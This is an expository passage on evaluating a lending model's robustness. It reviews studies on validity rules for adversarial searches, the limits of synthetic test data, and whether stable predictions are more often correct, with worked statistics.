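*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) measured how much validity rules change a result. The model it tested classifies network traffic as normal or as one of several kinds of attack, based on two numeric and two categorical inputs. The researchers started with 1,000 real records and ran programs that search for altered versions that the model classifies differently. Because these are worst-case searches, the results don't measure how often realistic errors would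 flip a prediction.

| Search program | Predictions changed without validity rules | Predictions changed with validity rules |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 81.8% | 42.9% |
| Boundary Attack | 68.8% | 9.4% |
| A2PM, designed for tables | not run | 89.2% |

Without the rules, HopSkipJump put values as high as 247,739 in columns that can only contain 0 or 1. The first two rows suggest that impossible records greatly exaggerated the model's instability, but the third shows that valid changes could alter almost nine predictions in ten. The team corrected the first two programs' records only after the search had finished, so some corrections probably undid flips that a better search could have achieved with valid values.

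Silva and colleagues also tried keeping the impossible records but giving them less weight, which made the model look more robust than it was. In the worst case, it scored 73 out of 100 for robustness with down-weighted impossible records, but only 13 with valid ones. A buyer should therefore replace impossible records with possible ones instead of down-weighting them. Silva and colleagues' rules check each attribute separately, so they would not catch a debt ratio that contradicts the income. The lender has to add a rule for this itself, preferably by recalculating the ratio after every change.

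Some contradictory records do occur in practice. If the lender's software corrects an income without updating the debt ratio, the model will receive the mismatched record, so the lender should test it.

### Groups missing from a small sample

A generative model fitted to 40 records cannot produce groups that are absent from them, however many records the lender asks it to generate. If 5 per cent of the lender's applicants are self-employed, a random sample of 40 has a 13 per cent chance of including none. For a group that makes up 2 per cent of applicants, the chance is 45 per cent. The lender could add a missing group by hand, but it would have to guess that group's incomes and debts, and the test would depend on those guesses.

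Synthetic records are also a poor substitute for real data when a group has only two or three members. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023) argue that a generative model can learn relationships from the whole dataset and apply them to a small group. That works if the group follows the same pattern as everyone else, but self-employed applicants, for instance, might have unusually irregular incomes, which two examples won't reveal. When the team cut some groups to fewer than ten records, the intervals for the model's performance on those groups became 0.1 to 0.2 wide. They advise collecting more data in such cases.

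Synthetic records don't enlarge the sample behind them either. If a lender tests 1,000 synthetic records based on 40 real ones and finds no unstable case, it still cannot claim an upper limit on the share of unstable applications below 7.2 per cent, the limit it would get from 40 stable real records.

Outside data can supply what the buyer's records lack. Ramineni and colleagues combine two datasets that share one attribute. A bank might know its applicants' savings and occupations, while a census gives occupation and race. The program draws an occupation, then draws savings from the bank's records for that occupation, and race from the census figures for the same occupation. The resulting records contain all three attributes, but the method assumes that savings and race are unrelated among people with the same occupation. A lender could use census figures in the same way to add a missing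 group, if it has reason to believe the equivalent assumption holds.

### Experiments with synthetic and real test data

The studies below show how much measured accuracy, error or fairness can change when synthetic records replace real ones. None of them measured flips, so they don't show how much a flip rate would change.

In 2023, van Breugel and colleagues found that synthetic records could give better estimates of a classifier's performance than the real records they were made from. The team trained classifiers on 8,400 records and fitted CTGAN, a model that generates synthetic records, to a separate test set of 2,100. They then generated equal numbers of records for each group, such as each race. They measured the classifiers' performance on the synthetic records and on the test set, and compared both results with performance on 19,600 further real records, which served as the truth.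 They repeated this ten times on each of five medical and financial datasets. For groups defined by two attributes, such as young women, the average error was 11.9 percentage points with synthetic records and 20.3 with the real test set.

Both errors are large, and chance does not seem to explain the second. The team left out groups with fewer than 100 records, and with 100 records, chance alone throws an accuracy estimate off by about 4 points on average. The errors also depended on the generator. For the race groups in Adult, CTGAN's errors ranged from 0.3 to 17.6 points, while those of another generator, TVAE, ranged from 24 to 38. CTGAN's worst error was for a group that made up 9 per cent of the data and had about 190 real records in the test set, enough to estimate accuracy with a standard error of less than 4 points.

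Ramineni and colleagues reported more encouraging results in 2025. They split each of three real datasets into two parts that shared one attribute, combined the parts into synthetic records, and compared fairness measures on the synthetic and real records. One of these measures, disparate impact, divides one group's approval rate by another's. It uses only the model's outputs, so it is closer to a flip rate than the others. For a decision tree, the synthetic and real figures for sex differed by as little as 0.002 on Adult and 0.015 on a set of 1,000 German credit records. The differences for age in the German data were larger. The two parts of each dataset came from the same people, which makes the task easier than combining a bank's records with a census.

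*Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) also reports that fairness measures on synthetic and original data agree well, differing by less than 0.1 on average. That may be accurate enough to reveal a large disparity between groups. But an error close to 0.1, or 10 percentage points, would make the result useless to a lender deciding whether a flip rate is 1 or 3 per cent.

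The clearest warning comes from Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*. They trained eight kinds of classifier on 30 per cent of each of three datasets and measured the true error on the other 70 per cent. They also fitted the synthetic data generator CTGAN to that 70 per cent, which is far more data than a buyer with 40 records would have. The table gives the lowest and highest error among the eight classifiers.

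| Dataset | True error | Error on synthetic records | Largest gap for one classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creditworthiness of loan applicants | 17.4% to 27.2% | 20.6% to 35.6% | 8.3 points |
| Response to a bank's marketing | 9.4% to 11.7% | 18.4% to 24.3% | 14.9 points |
| Adult | 13.4% to 22.0% | 14.2% to 21.6% | 2.7 points |

On the marketing data, the error measured on synthetic records was between 1.7 and 2.6 times the true error for every classifier. The decision tree had the lowest true error but the highest error on synthetic records, so a buyer comparing vendors on those records would have rejected the best model.

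Wrong labels may explain much of this. One classifier, a boosted-tree model, had a true error of 9.7 per cent and an error of 18.4 per cent on the synthetic records. If wrong labels were the only cause and were independent of the model's own errors, about 11 per cent of the synthetic labels must have been wrong. Wrong labels would not affect a stability test, but a wrong mix of records would, and the experiment does not separate the two.

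No generator was reliably best. TVAE did worst in van Breugel and colleagues' comparison. But when Hoang Thanh and colleagues compared four generators on the marketing data, TVAE gave the estimate closest to the true error for two of the three classifiers. Results also varied between experiments with the same generator. For one classifier with a true error of 10.9 per cent, the estimate using CTGAN was 22.2 per cent in the main experiment and 12.1 per cent in the comparison of four generators.

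To fix this, Hoang Thanh and colleagues keep only synthetic records that lie near real labelled ones and choose among them to raise a lower bound on the error. This brought the estimates for the marketing data to within 2.6 points of the truth. But the method used 500 labelled real records, and a buyer with that many could run a good stability test on them directly.

Synthetic text has similar problems. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) compared five language models that answer questions from a collection of documents, and their rankings often differed substantially between synthetic questions and questions written by people. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) found that synthetic tests often overrate search systems based on language models. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), language models performed very differently when marking real students'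 mathematical reasoning than when marking synthetic answers. A lender that tests a model on job descriptions invented by a language model could therefore get a misleading flip rate.

*Synthetic Artifact Auditing* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that text classifiers trained mostly on real text are less confident about synthetic text, and that those trained on synthetic text are more confident about it. If that is right, predictions on invented job descriptions would have smaller margins and flip more often if the model was trained mostly on real text, and would look too stable if it was trained on synthetic text. The lender should ask the vendor which kind of text it used.

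### Checks against a few real records

The lender can run some checks on its own computers before it sends anything to the vendor. It should first count the synthetic records that break known rules, such as those whose debt ratio doesn't match their debts and income. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) similarly scores a generator by whether its records follow domain knowledge. Next, the lender can compare the distribution of each attribute in the synthetic and real data, and then the relationships between pairs of attributes.

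The buyer can also train a classifier to tell real records from synthetic ones, as *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?* (2025) proposes. The closer the classifier's accuracy is to chance, the better the synthetic records. But with 40 real and 40 synthetic records, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 5 or 6 percentage points, so the check can reveal only obvious differences.

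Synthetic records that pass these checks can still be unsuitable. *TabularBench* (2024) reports that adding one generator's records to a loan dataset ruined the models trained on it, although the distributions of the records' attributes and labels looked normal. The team compared these records with harmless ones from other generators and found no evident property that explained the failure.

For a stability test, the most useful check is to compare margins. The lender sends the model both synthetic records and unaltered real ones, then compares the share of each that lies near the threshold. This takes one query per record and no labels. Suppose 3 per cent of the synthetic records lie near the threshold. If the same were true of real applications, a sample of 40 would contain four or more such records only 3 per cent of the time, so finding four would be good evidence of a mismatch. But if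 the real share were 10 per cent, the lender would detect the mismatch only 58 per cent of the time. With 100 real records and a cutoff of seven, it would do so 88 per cent of the time.

If the vendor returns only decisions, the lender can apply the same perturbations to both sets and compare the flip rates. It can also repeat the test with several generators, or with several fits of the same one, to see how much the result varies. Close agreement is only weak reassurance, because the generators all depend on the same real records and would miss the same groups.

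A lender that can send 100 real applications should use those to estimate the flip rate and keep synthetic ones for rare cases. If it cannot send any, it can run both the real and synthetic applications in-house through the model it already uses for lending. The new vendor's model will give different margins, but if the synthetic applications are farther from the threshold than the real ones under the old model, the lender has good reason to distrust a low flip rate under the new one.

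## Whether a stable prediction is more likely to be correct

A flip rate limits how much input errors can change a model's error rate, not the error rate itself. Stable predictions may still be right more often than unstable ones, depending on the model and the data.

### What a flip rate implies about errors

Suppose a model makes a two-class decision, such as approve or refuse, and a perturbation leaves the correct answer unchanged. The model can then be wrong about a perturbed record in two ways. Either it was wrong about the original and the decision did not flip, or it was right about the original and the decision flipped. If e is the error rate on the original records, a the flip rate among the wrong decisions and b the flip rate among the right ones, the error rate on the perturbed records is

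e′ = e(1 − a) + (1 − e)b.

The overall flip rate is F = ea + (1 − e)b. The change in the error rate, e′ − e, is (1 − e)b − ea. Neither (1 − e)b nor ea is negative, and they add up to F, so the error rate can rise or fall by at most F.

A buyer who compares only flip rates can choose the less accurate model. Suppose one model is wrong on 5 per cent of cases, and perturbing the records flips 4 per cent of its right answers and 4 per cent of its wrong ones. Its error rate on the perturbed records is 0.05 × 0.96 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 8.6 per cent. The increase of 3.6 points is slightly less than the flip rate because a few flips turn wrong answers into right ones. A second model that is wrong on 30 per cent of cases and never flips has the lower flip rate, but its error rate stays at 30 per cent.

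The bound also holds for more than two classes, but the formula for e′ does not, because a flip can then lead from one wrong answer to another. The bound is useful when a vendor has measured accuracy on clean records. If the vendor reports an error rate of 5 per cent and the buyer's own input errors flip 4 per cent of predictions, the buyer should expect an error rate of at most 9 per cent, provided its cases are otherwise similar to the vendor's.

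Flips also put a lower limit on the error rate, even without labels. As with equivalent records, one of the two decisions in each flip must be wrong, so the error rates on the original and perturbed records add up to at least the flip rate, F. If F is 20 per cent, the average of the two error rates must be at least 10 per cent. A flip rate of 0 doesn't narrow the range of possible error rates, since the model could be right or wrong every time.

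A stable prediction is more likely to be correct if the model's wrong answers flip more often than its right ones. In the 4 per cent example, both flip at the same rate, so stable predictions are wrong 5 per cent of the time, as are those that flip. Suppose another model is also wrong on 5 per cent of cases, but its wrong answers flip 40 per cent of the time and its right answers 2 per cent of the time. Its overall flip rate is 3.9 per cent, but 51 per cent of the predictions that flip were originally wrong, compared with 3 per cent of those that do not. Because the two models' overall flip rates are almost the same, a buyer cannot tell them apart without labels.

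There is a reason to expect wrong answers to flip more often. Records close to the decision threshold flip most easily, and if the score reflects the real risk, they are also the hardest to judge. But this connection soon weakens further from the threshold. Suppose the lender's score z were exactly the natural logarithm of the odds that an applicant repays, so that the odds are even at the threshold. With the lender's usual independent errors, approvals would then look like this:

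| Score | Flip probability | Chance that the approval is a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40% | 49% |
| 0.28 | 8.3% | 43% |
| 0.75 | 0.01% | 32% |
| 3 | practically 0 | 5% |

An approval with a score of 0.75 almost never flips, yet nearly a third of such approvals are mistakes. The flip probability measures only the effect of errors in the lender's records, and here those errors create much less uncertainty than the information about the applicant that the records leave out.

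### Models that are too stable

A model that always gives the same output is perfectly stable, and a vendor can make a model more stable by having it ignore some of its inputs. If the vendor removed income from the lending formula and adjusted the threshold, errors in the income data could no longer flip any decision. But the model would also give an applicant the same answer before and after losing a job.

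In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers that keep the same answer when the correct answer changes. They made small changes to images so that people assigned them to a different class but the classifier's answer stayed the same. Some of the classifiers had been proven to keep their answer under any change of that size. The proofs were correct, but for these images the answer should have changed. Training a classifier to resist small changes made this fault worse.

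The lender faces the same conflict. A fall of 0.4 in the applicant's recorded income turns the approval into a refusal. That change is a fault if a clerk misread the payslip, but it may be right if the applicant's pay really fell. The model receives the same number in both cases, so making it less responsive would prevent some wrong refusals over misread payslips but cause some wrong approvals after real pay cuts. More accurate records would help with both kinds of mistake.

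### Models that passed for stability and failed other tests

In *RISED*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested stability alongside other properties that matter before a hospital starts using a model. They depart from the usual vocabulary, calling stability "reliability" and using "sensitivity" for the effect of moving the decision threshold.

The first test measures stability. It applies several perturbations to every patient's record, calculates the share of decisions that each one flips, and averages these shares. The average may be at most 5 per cent. The second test compares how well the model ranks patients in different groups, such as age groups. It uses the AUROC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROCs of the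 best and worst groups may differ by at most 0.05. The third test moves the decision threshold from 0.5 to values between 0.10 and 0.90 and records the largest share of decisions that change, which may be at most 10 per cent.

Like the lender, the team uses three verdicts, and a result is inconclusive if its 95 per cent interval includes the limit. The framework also checks speed and the consistency of explanations, and every patient dataset passed these checks. It compares scores with medical need as well, but this comparison does not count towards the verdict.

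The team trained boosted trees on one synthetic and six real sets of patient data, then ran the same tests on three datasets about credit and income:

| Data and outcome | AUROC | Average flip rate | Gap between groups | Decisions changed by moving the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic patients, adverse event | 0.961 | 6.4%, fail | 0.059, inconclusive | 19.9%, fail |
| Heart disease patients, 1989 | 0.867 | 7.8%, inconclusive | 0.118, inconclusive | 34.4%, fail |
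| Diabetes patients, 1999–2008, readmission | 0.636 | 0.04%, pass | 0.262, fail | 49.1%, fail |
| US health interviews 2024, heart disease | 0.836 | 1.1%, pass | 0.328, fail | 22.5%, fail |
| US health interviews 2023, diabetes | 0.839 | 1.7%, pass | 0.183, fail | 32.5%, fail |
| US health examinations 2021–2023, diabetes | 0.964 | 2.7%, pass | 0.075, inconclusive | 9.8%, inconclusive |
| US telephone survey 2024, heart disease | 0.767 | 3.6%, pass | 0.233, fail | 64.2%, fail |
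| German credit | 0.655 | 0.9%, pass | 0.059, inconclusive | 88.5%, fail |
| Adult, income | 0.890 | 1.2%, pass | 0.108, fail | 33.9%, fail |
| US census microdata, income | 0.866 | 2.1%, pass | 0.053, inconclusive | 39.4%, fail |

The diabetes readmission model has by far the lowest flip rate, at 0.04%. This is 1/125 of the limit, or about two orders of magnitude below it, rather than the three stated in the paper. But the model also has the lowest AUROC in the table and clearly failed both other tests.

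The model may be so stable because it hardly responds to its inputs. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, is 0.096. If about 11 per cent of the patients were readmitted, a model that gave every patient a probability of 11 per cent would score 0.098, which is nearly as good. Most of the model's predicted probabilities are probably far below the threshold of 0.5, so small perturbations cannot flip its decisions. The threshold test supports this, since about half the decisions changed when the threshold moved, most likely down to 0.10.

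Across the ten datasets, models with a higher AUROC tended to have higher flip rates, with a rank correlation of 0.64. Ten datasets are too few to establish a rule, but they give a buyer no reason to treat a low flip rate as a sign of accuracy. Models with similar accuracy can also differ in stability. On the synthetic patients, three types of model had AUROCs between 0.955 and 0.963, but flip rates of 6.4 per cent for boosted trees, 2.7 per cent for logistic regression and 1.9 per cent for a random forest.

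Failures on the other tests should also be interpreted with some caution. To pass the threshold test, a model may score at most 10 per cent of patients between 0.10 and 0.50, and at most 10 per cent between 0.50 and 0.90. A model that predicts moderate risks will usually fail even if they are accurate, while one that gives everybody 5 per cent will pass. None of the ten models passed this test. The group comparison is sensitive to small groups. In the 2024 health interviews, two groups had about 14 and 26 people in the test data, and leaving them out reduced the gap from 0.328 to 0.221, which is still a failure.

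The stability passes also cover only a limited set of changes to the data. For the synthetic patients, these were two levels of random noise and two slight rescalings of age. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe random noise as a baseline and advise hospitals to test real changes, such as a switch between versions of the diagnosis codes.

Bellibatlu and colleagues' main historical example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, Wong and colleagues compared its alerts with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that the model had an AUROC of 0.63 and missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases, although it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all stays. The model therefore caught 33 per cent of cases, while random alerts at the same rate would have caught 18 per cent.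 Its maker, Epic, revised the model in 2022 and 2023, so these figures do not describe the current version.

Wong and colleagues could find the missed cases only because they knew which patients had developed sepsis. A score that stayed low under every perturbation would have counted as stable, even for a patient with sepsis.

### Whether accurate models are usually stable

The strongest claim for a link between stability and correctness comes from research on language models. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that a model becomes stable on a task once it has mastered it. They gave nine models 100 questions from each of six datasets, which ranged from judging film reviews to graduate-level science. They asked each question in 24 ways that should have produced the same answer, with changes such as paraphrasing it, using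 different worked examples, adding random characters or changing the model's temperature. They counted a model as consistent on a question only if all 24 answers agreed.

Across the 54 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy explained 92.4 per cent of the variance in consistency. On the film reviews, the models were right 95 to 97 per cent of the time and consistent on 81 to 94 per cent of the questions. If their chance of answering each version of a question correctly had been independent and equal to their accuracy, they would have been consistent on only 33 to 54 per cent. Existing results for ten datasets of questions about tables showed a similar pattern, with a correlation of 0.91 between average accuracy and stability.

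Models can easily exceed the consistency expected from independent answers, because some questions are easier than others and a model will tend to get all versions of those right. A program that called every review positive would also exceed it, with perfect consistency, while being wrong about every negative review. The study therefore doesn't show that consistency implies accuracy in general, but it does show that the language models it tested rarely combined high consistency with low accuracy.

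Most of the correlation also comes from comparing easy tasks with hard ones, whereas a buyer usually compares several models on one task. Within a single task, accuracy was a poorer guide to consistency. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78 per cent of the questions and the smaller on 56 per cent. The study left out closed models because of their cost and tested only light changes to the prompt.

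Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that very high accuracy on a task is a good sign that a model is also stable and ready for use. Even if they are right, this helps only a buyer who has the labels to measure accuracy. A buyer without labels wants to infer accuracy from stability, and the *RISED* results show how that inference can fail.

More accurate models were also not always more stable in a 2026 study by Singh, Shaikh and colleagues. *ASD-Bench* trained 17 versions of various models to predict the result of a ten-question autism screening questionnaire. It measured robustness as one minus the average loss of accuracy under several perturbations, which requires labels. Ten of the 17 made no errors on the adult test data, but several of those lost about 24 percentage points of accuracy under random noise. A simple neural network that had made a few errors lost no accuracy. Among adolescents,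 TabNet had one of the best robustness scores, 0.980, with an F1 score of 0.768. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one figure, and 1 is perfect. The model with the best F1 score, 0.837, had the worst robustness, 0.815.

The adult result may reflect the perturbation more than the models. Three different models that had made no errors all lost 24.3 points, which is 36 of the 148 test records. About 26 per cent of the adults had a positive result, so the models may have missed nearly all of them once noise was added. The questionnaire data contain only zeros and ones, and the noise turned some ones into values such as 0.9 that never occur in practice. The data also came from a single app, and the team used only one split between training and test records.

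In federated learning, several organisations train one model together without sharing their data. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, 2026) scores each participant's contribution to the model's accuracy and, separately, to its "reliability", defined as one minus the flip rate under random noise. The two sets of scores were largely independent, so data that make a model more accurate need not make it more stable. This evidence concerns participants rather than single predictions. The definition also doesn't measure whether predictions are correct, so a vendor could report a "reliability" of 98 per cent for a model that is usually wrong.

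### Stable predictions and retrained models

Stability under small changes can help predict whether a decision would stay the same after retraining. *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) studied language models that read a table row as text, such as "The income is 36,000". The researchers trained 40 versions of a model on the same examples, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. The versions were about equally accurate, but for 6 to 29 per cent of records, depending on the dataset and the number of training examples, at least two versions gave different decisions.

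For an applicant with such a record, the decision depends partly on which seed the vendor happened to use. Training 40 models to find these records is expensive, so the team proposed a measure that needs only one. The program makes k slightly altered copies of a record and calculates

S = average confidence in the copies − average difference between the confidence in each copy and in the original.

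Here confidence means the probability the model gives to the class it predicted for the original record. Suppose that probability is 0.9 for the original and 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 for three copies. The average over the copies is 0.7 and their average difference from the original is 0.2, so S is 0.5. A record with a confidence of 0.7 for the original and every copy has an S of 0.7, so it counts as more stable even though the model was less confident about the original.

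With 128 training examples, the team compared S for each record with how often pairs of the 40 models disagreed about it. The rank correlation, in absolute value, was 0.96 on Adult, compared with 0.62 for confidence alone, and 0.91 on data about cars, compared with 0.26. On German credit, the dataset closest to the lender's problem, S did slightly worse than confidence, at 0.54 against 0.57. Measures that left out average confidence and used only the differences between copies did worse than S, so part of its success comes from confidence.

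Hamman and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Under certain assumptions, the confidence of the ideal model that training aims at is at least S − ε with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−kε² / 32).

The experiments used 30 retrained models. With that number and an ε of 0.1, the formula guarantees a probability of only about 1 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent would take about 9,600 retrained models, and even then ε must be larger than a quantity that depends on how much those models vary. The correlations are therefore the useful evidence, rather than the guarantee.

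Retrained models can agree and still be wrong, because all 40 started from the same language model and learned from the same examples, so they can share a mistake. The team tested correctness more directly on about 100,000 records of hospital readmissions. The average S was 0.871 for correct predictions and 0.573 for incorrect ones, while average confidence differed much less, at 0.899 and 0.797.

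There are two reasons to doubt this apparently strong evidence that stable predictions are more often right. First, the paper reports that 22 per cent of the predictions had a confidence below 0.75 and an S of at least 0.75, which is impossible if confidence and S refer to the same class. S can never exceed the confidence in the original prediction, because a copy with higher confidence adds only the original's confidence to the average, and a copy with lower confidence adds less. One of the calculations may therefore be wrong.

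Second, the separation seems too good. If S followed a bell curve in each group, with the averages and spreads in the paper, a cutoff of 0.72 would correctly sort about 85 per cent of the right predictions and 85 per cent of the wrong ones. Reversing every prediction below the cutoff would then make about 85 per cent of all predictions right, however accurate the model was before. Hospital readmissions are hard to predict, so that would be a remarkable result. The bell curves are only a rough guide, because S cannot exceed 1, but someone should repeat the experiment before a buyer relies on it.

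A buyer with black-box access cannot calculate S as the team did, because the program alters the numbers that represent the text inside the model. The buyer could ask the vendor to calculate S, or use the same formula with perturbed records and the scores the vendor returns, though that version would need its own test.

### Perturbing the model's probabilities

*Robustness quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) leaves the record unchanged and perturbs what the model has learned. The method applies to generative classifiers, which estimate how common each combination of attributes and outcome is. It measures how wrong those estimates could be before the prediction for one record changes.

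Suppose a lender sorts incomes and debt ratios into broad bands. The model estimates that 3 per cent of all applicants are in the same bands as this applicant and repay, and 1 per cent are in the same bands and default. It therefore predicts repayment with a confidence of 75 per cent. Now replace a share ε of the estimated population with applicants of any kind, chosen to do the most damage. The worst choice is to make them all defaulters in the same bands. The prediction changes when

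(1 − ε) × 0.03 = (1 − ε) × 0.01 + ε,

which gives an ε of 0.02 / 1.02, or about 2 per cent. For a rarer applicant, with estimates of 0.3 and 0.1 per cent, the confidence is still 75 per cent but ε is only 0.2 per cent. The measure therefore gives less credit to predictions about unusual cases, where the model has usually learned from fewer examples.

Detavernier and De Bock tested whether the measure identifies correct predictions, using artificial data with three classes and four attributes. They trained a simple classifier on 25, 50 or 100 records, sometimes drawn from a different distribution from the test data, and used 100 training sets for each combination of size and distribution shift. They then sorted 1,000 test predictions from most to least robust and calculated the accuracy of the top 10 per cent, the top 20 per cent and so on. If robustness indicates correctness, accuracy should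 be highest at the top of the list.

Stable predictions were more likely to be correct. With 100 training records and no shift in the data, the robustness measures identified correct predictions about as well as five standard measures of uncertainty, including the model's confidence. With fewer records or a larger shift, they did better, and their results varied less from one training set to another.

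This is more direct evidence than a correlation between whole datasets, because it ranks individual predictions and checks whether each is correct. But the researchers acknowledge that the data were artificial and the classifier very simple. The method also needs the model's estimates of how common each combination is, which a vendor's product normally does not return. Perturbing the lender's records measures something different, since a prediction can stay the same under every recording error and still depend on a handful of training examples.

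### Weighting local failures by how often cases occur

Some researchers try to calculate how often a model will be wrong in use from many local tests. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) proposed this in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*. An operational profile is a description of how often each kind of case occurs in actual use. The method divides all possible inputs into small cells, estimates the probability of a wrong answer in each cell, and adds up the results:

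probability of a wrong decision = sum over all cells of (share of cases in the cell × probability of a wrong decision in the cell).

Suppose the lender used three large groups instead of small cells. Employees make up 70 per cent of applicants, and the model is wrong about 2 per cent of them. Self-employed people make up 20 per cent, and the model is wrong about 8 per cent of them. For the remaining 10 per cent of applicants, the error rate is 20 per cent. The overall error rate is 1.4 + 1.6 + 2.0 = 5 per cent. If the lender moves into a market where the shares are 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the error rate rises to 7.4 per cent, although the model has not changed.

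The calculation needs labels because the figure for each cell is the probability that the model's answer is wrong, not the probability that it flips. If a model approves every applicant in a cell where all should be refused, its flip rate there is 0 and its error rate is 100 per cent. Without labels, the tester would enter 0 for that cell. Weighting flip rates by the operational profile gives a better estimate of the overall flip rate, but it doesn't give an error rate.

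Zhao and colleagues need fewer labels because they make each cell so small that all inputs in it should have the same correct answer, so one label covers the whole cell. This assumption is reasonable for photographs, since a slightly altered picture of a car is still a picture of a car. It is less reasonable for loans, because two applicants with nearly identical records may differ in whether they repay. With many attributes, there are also so many cells that a buyer would have labelled cases in almost none of them.

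### An experiment on the buyer's labelled cases

A buyer that has some labels can test whether stable predictions are more likely to be correct on its own data. The lender could take 1,000 past loans whose outcomes it knows and that the vendor did not use for training, using each record as it was when the applicant applied. It would run the new model on the unaltered records, mark each decision as right or wrong, and then estimate each record's flip probability with perturbations it chose beforehand.

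Suppose 100 of the 1,000 loans have a flip probability above 5 per cent, and the model is wrong on 25 of them. It is wrong on 72 of the other 900, or 8 per cent. The difference between the two error rates is 17 percentage points with a standard error of 4.4, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 100 loans in total, the same percentages would give a standard error of about 14 points, and the lender could conclude very little.

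Despite this clear difference, most of the errors are among the stable predictions. If the lender sent the 100 unstable applications to human reviewers, they would see 25 of the 97 wrong decisions, compared with about ten in a random selection of 100. The test helps, but the other 72 would still go through without review.

The lender should also check whether perturbing the records adds information beyond the score. It can select the 100 applications with the smallest margins and count the wrong decisions among them. If there are about 25 again, the margin works just as well and takes one query per application instead of hundreds. If there are only 15, the flip probability probably reflects something the margin misses, such as a jump in a tree model or an unusually large recording error. A lender that receives only decisions, not scores, has no margin to compare, so the flip probability may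 be worth using even if it adds nothing to the score.

The lender knows the outcomes only of loans it approved, so the experiment cannot show whether stable predictions are more likely to be correct for the kinds of applicants the lender used to refuse. If stable and unstable predictions are wrong equally often, the lender should choose applications for human review in some other way.
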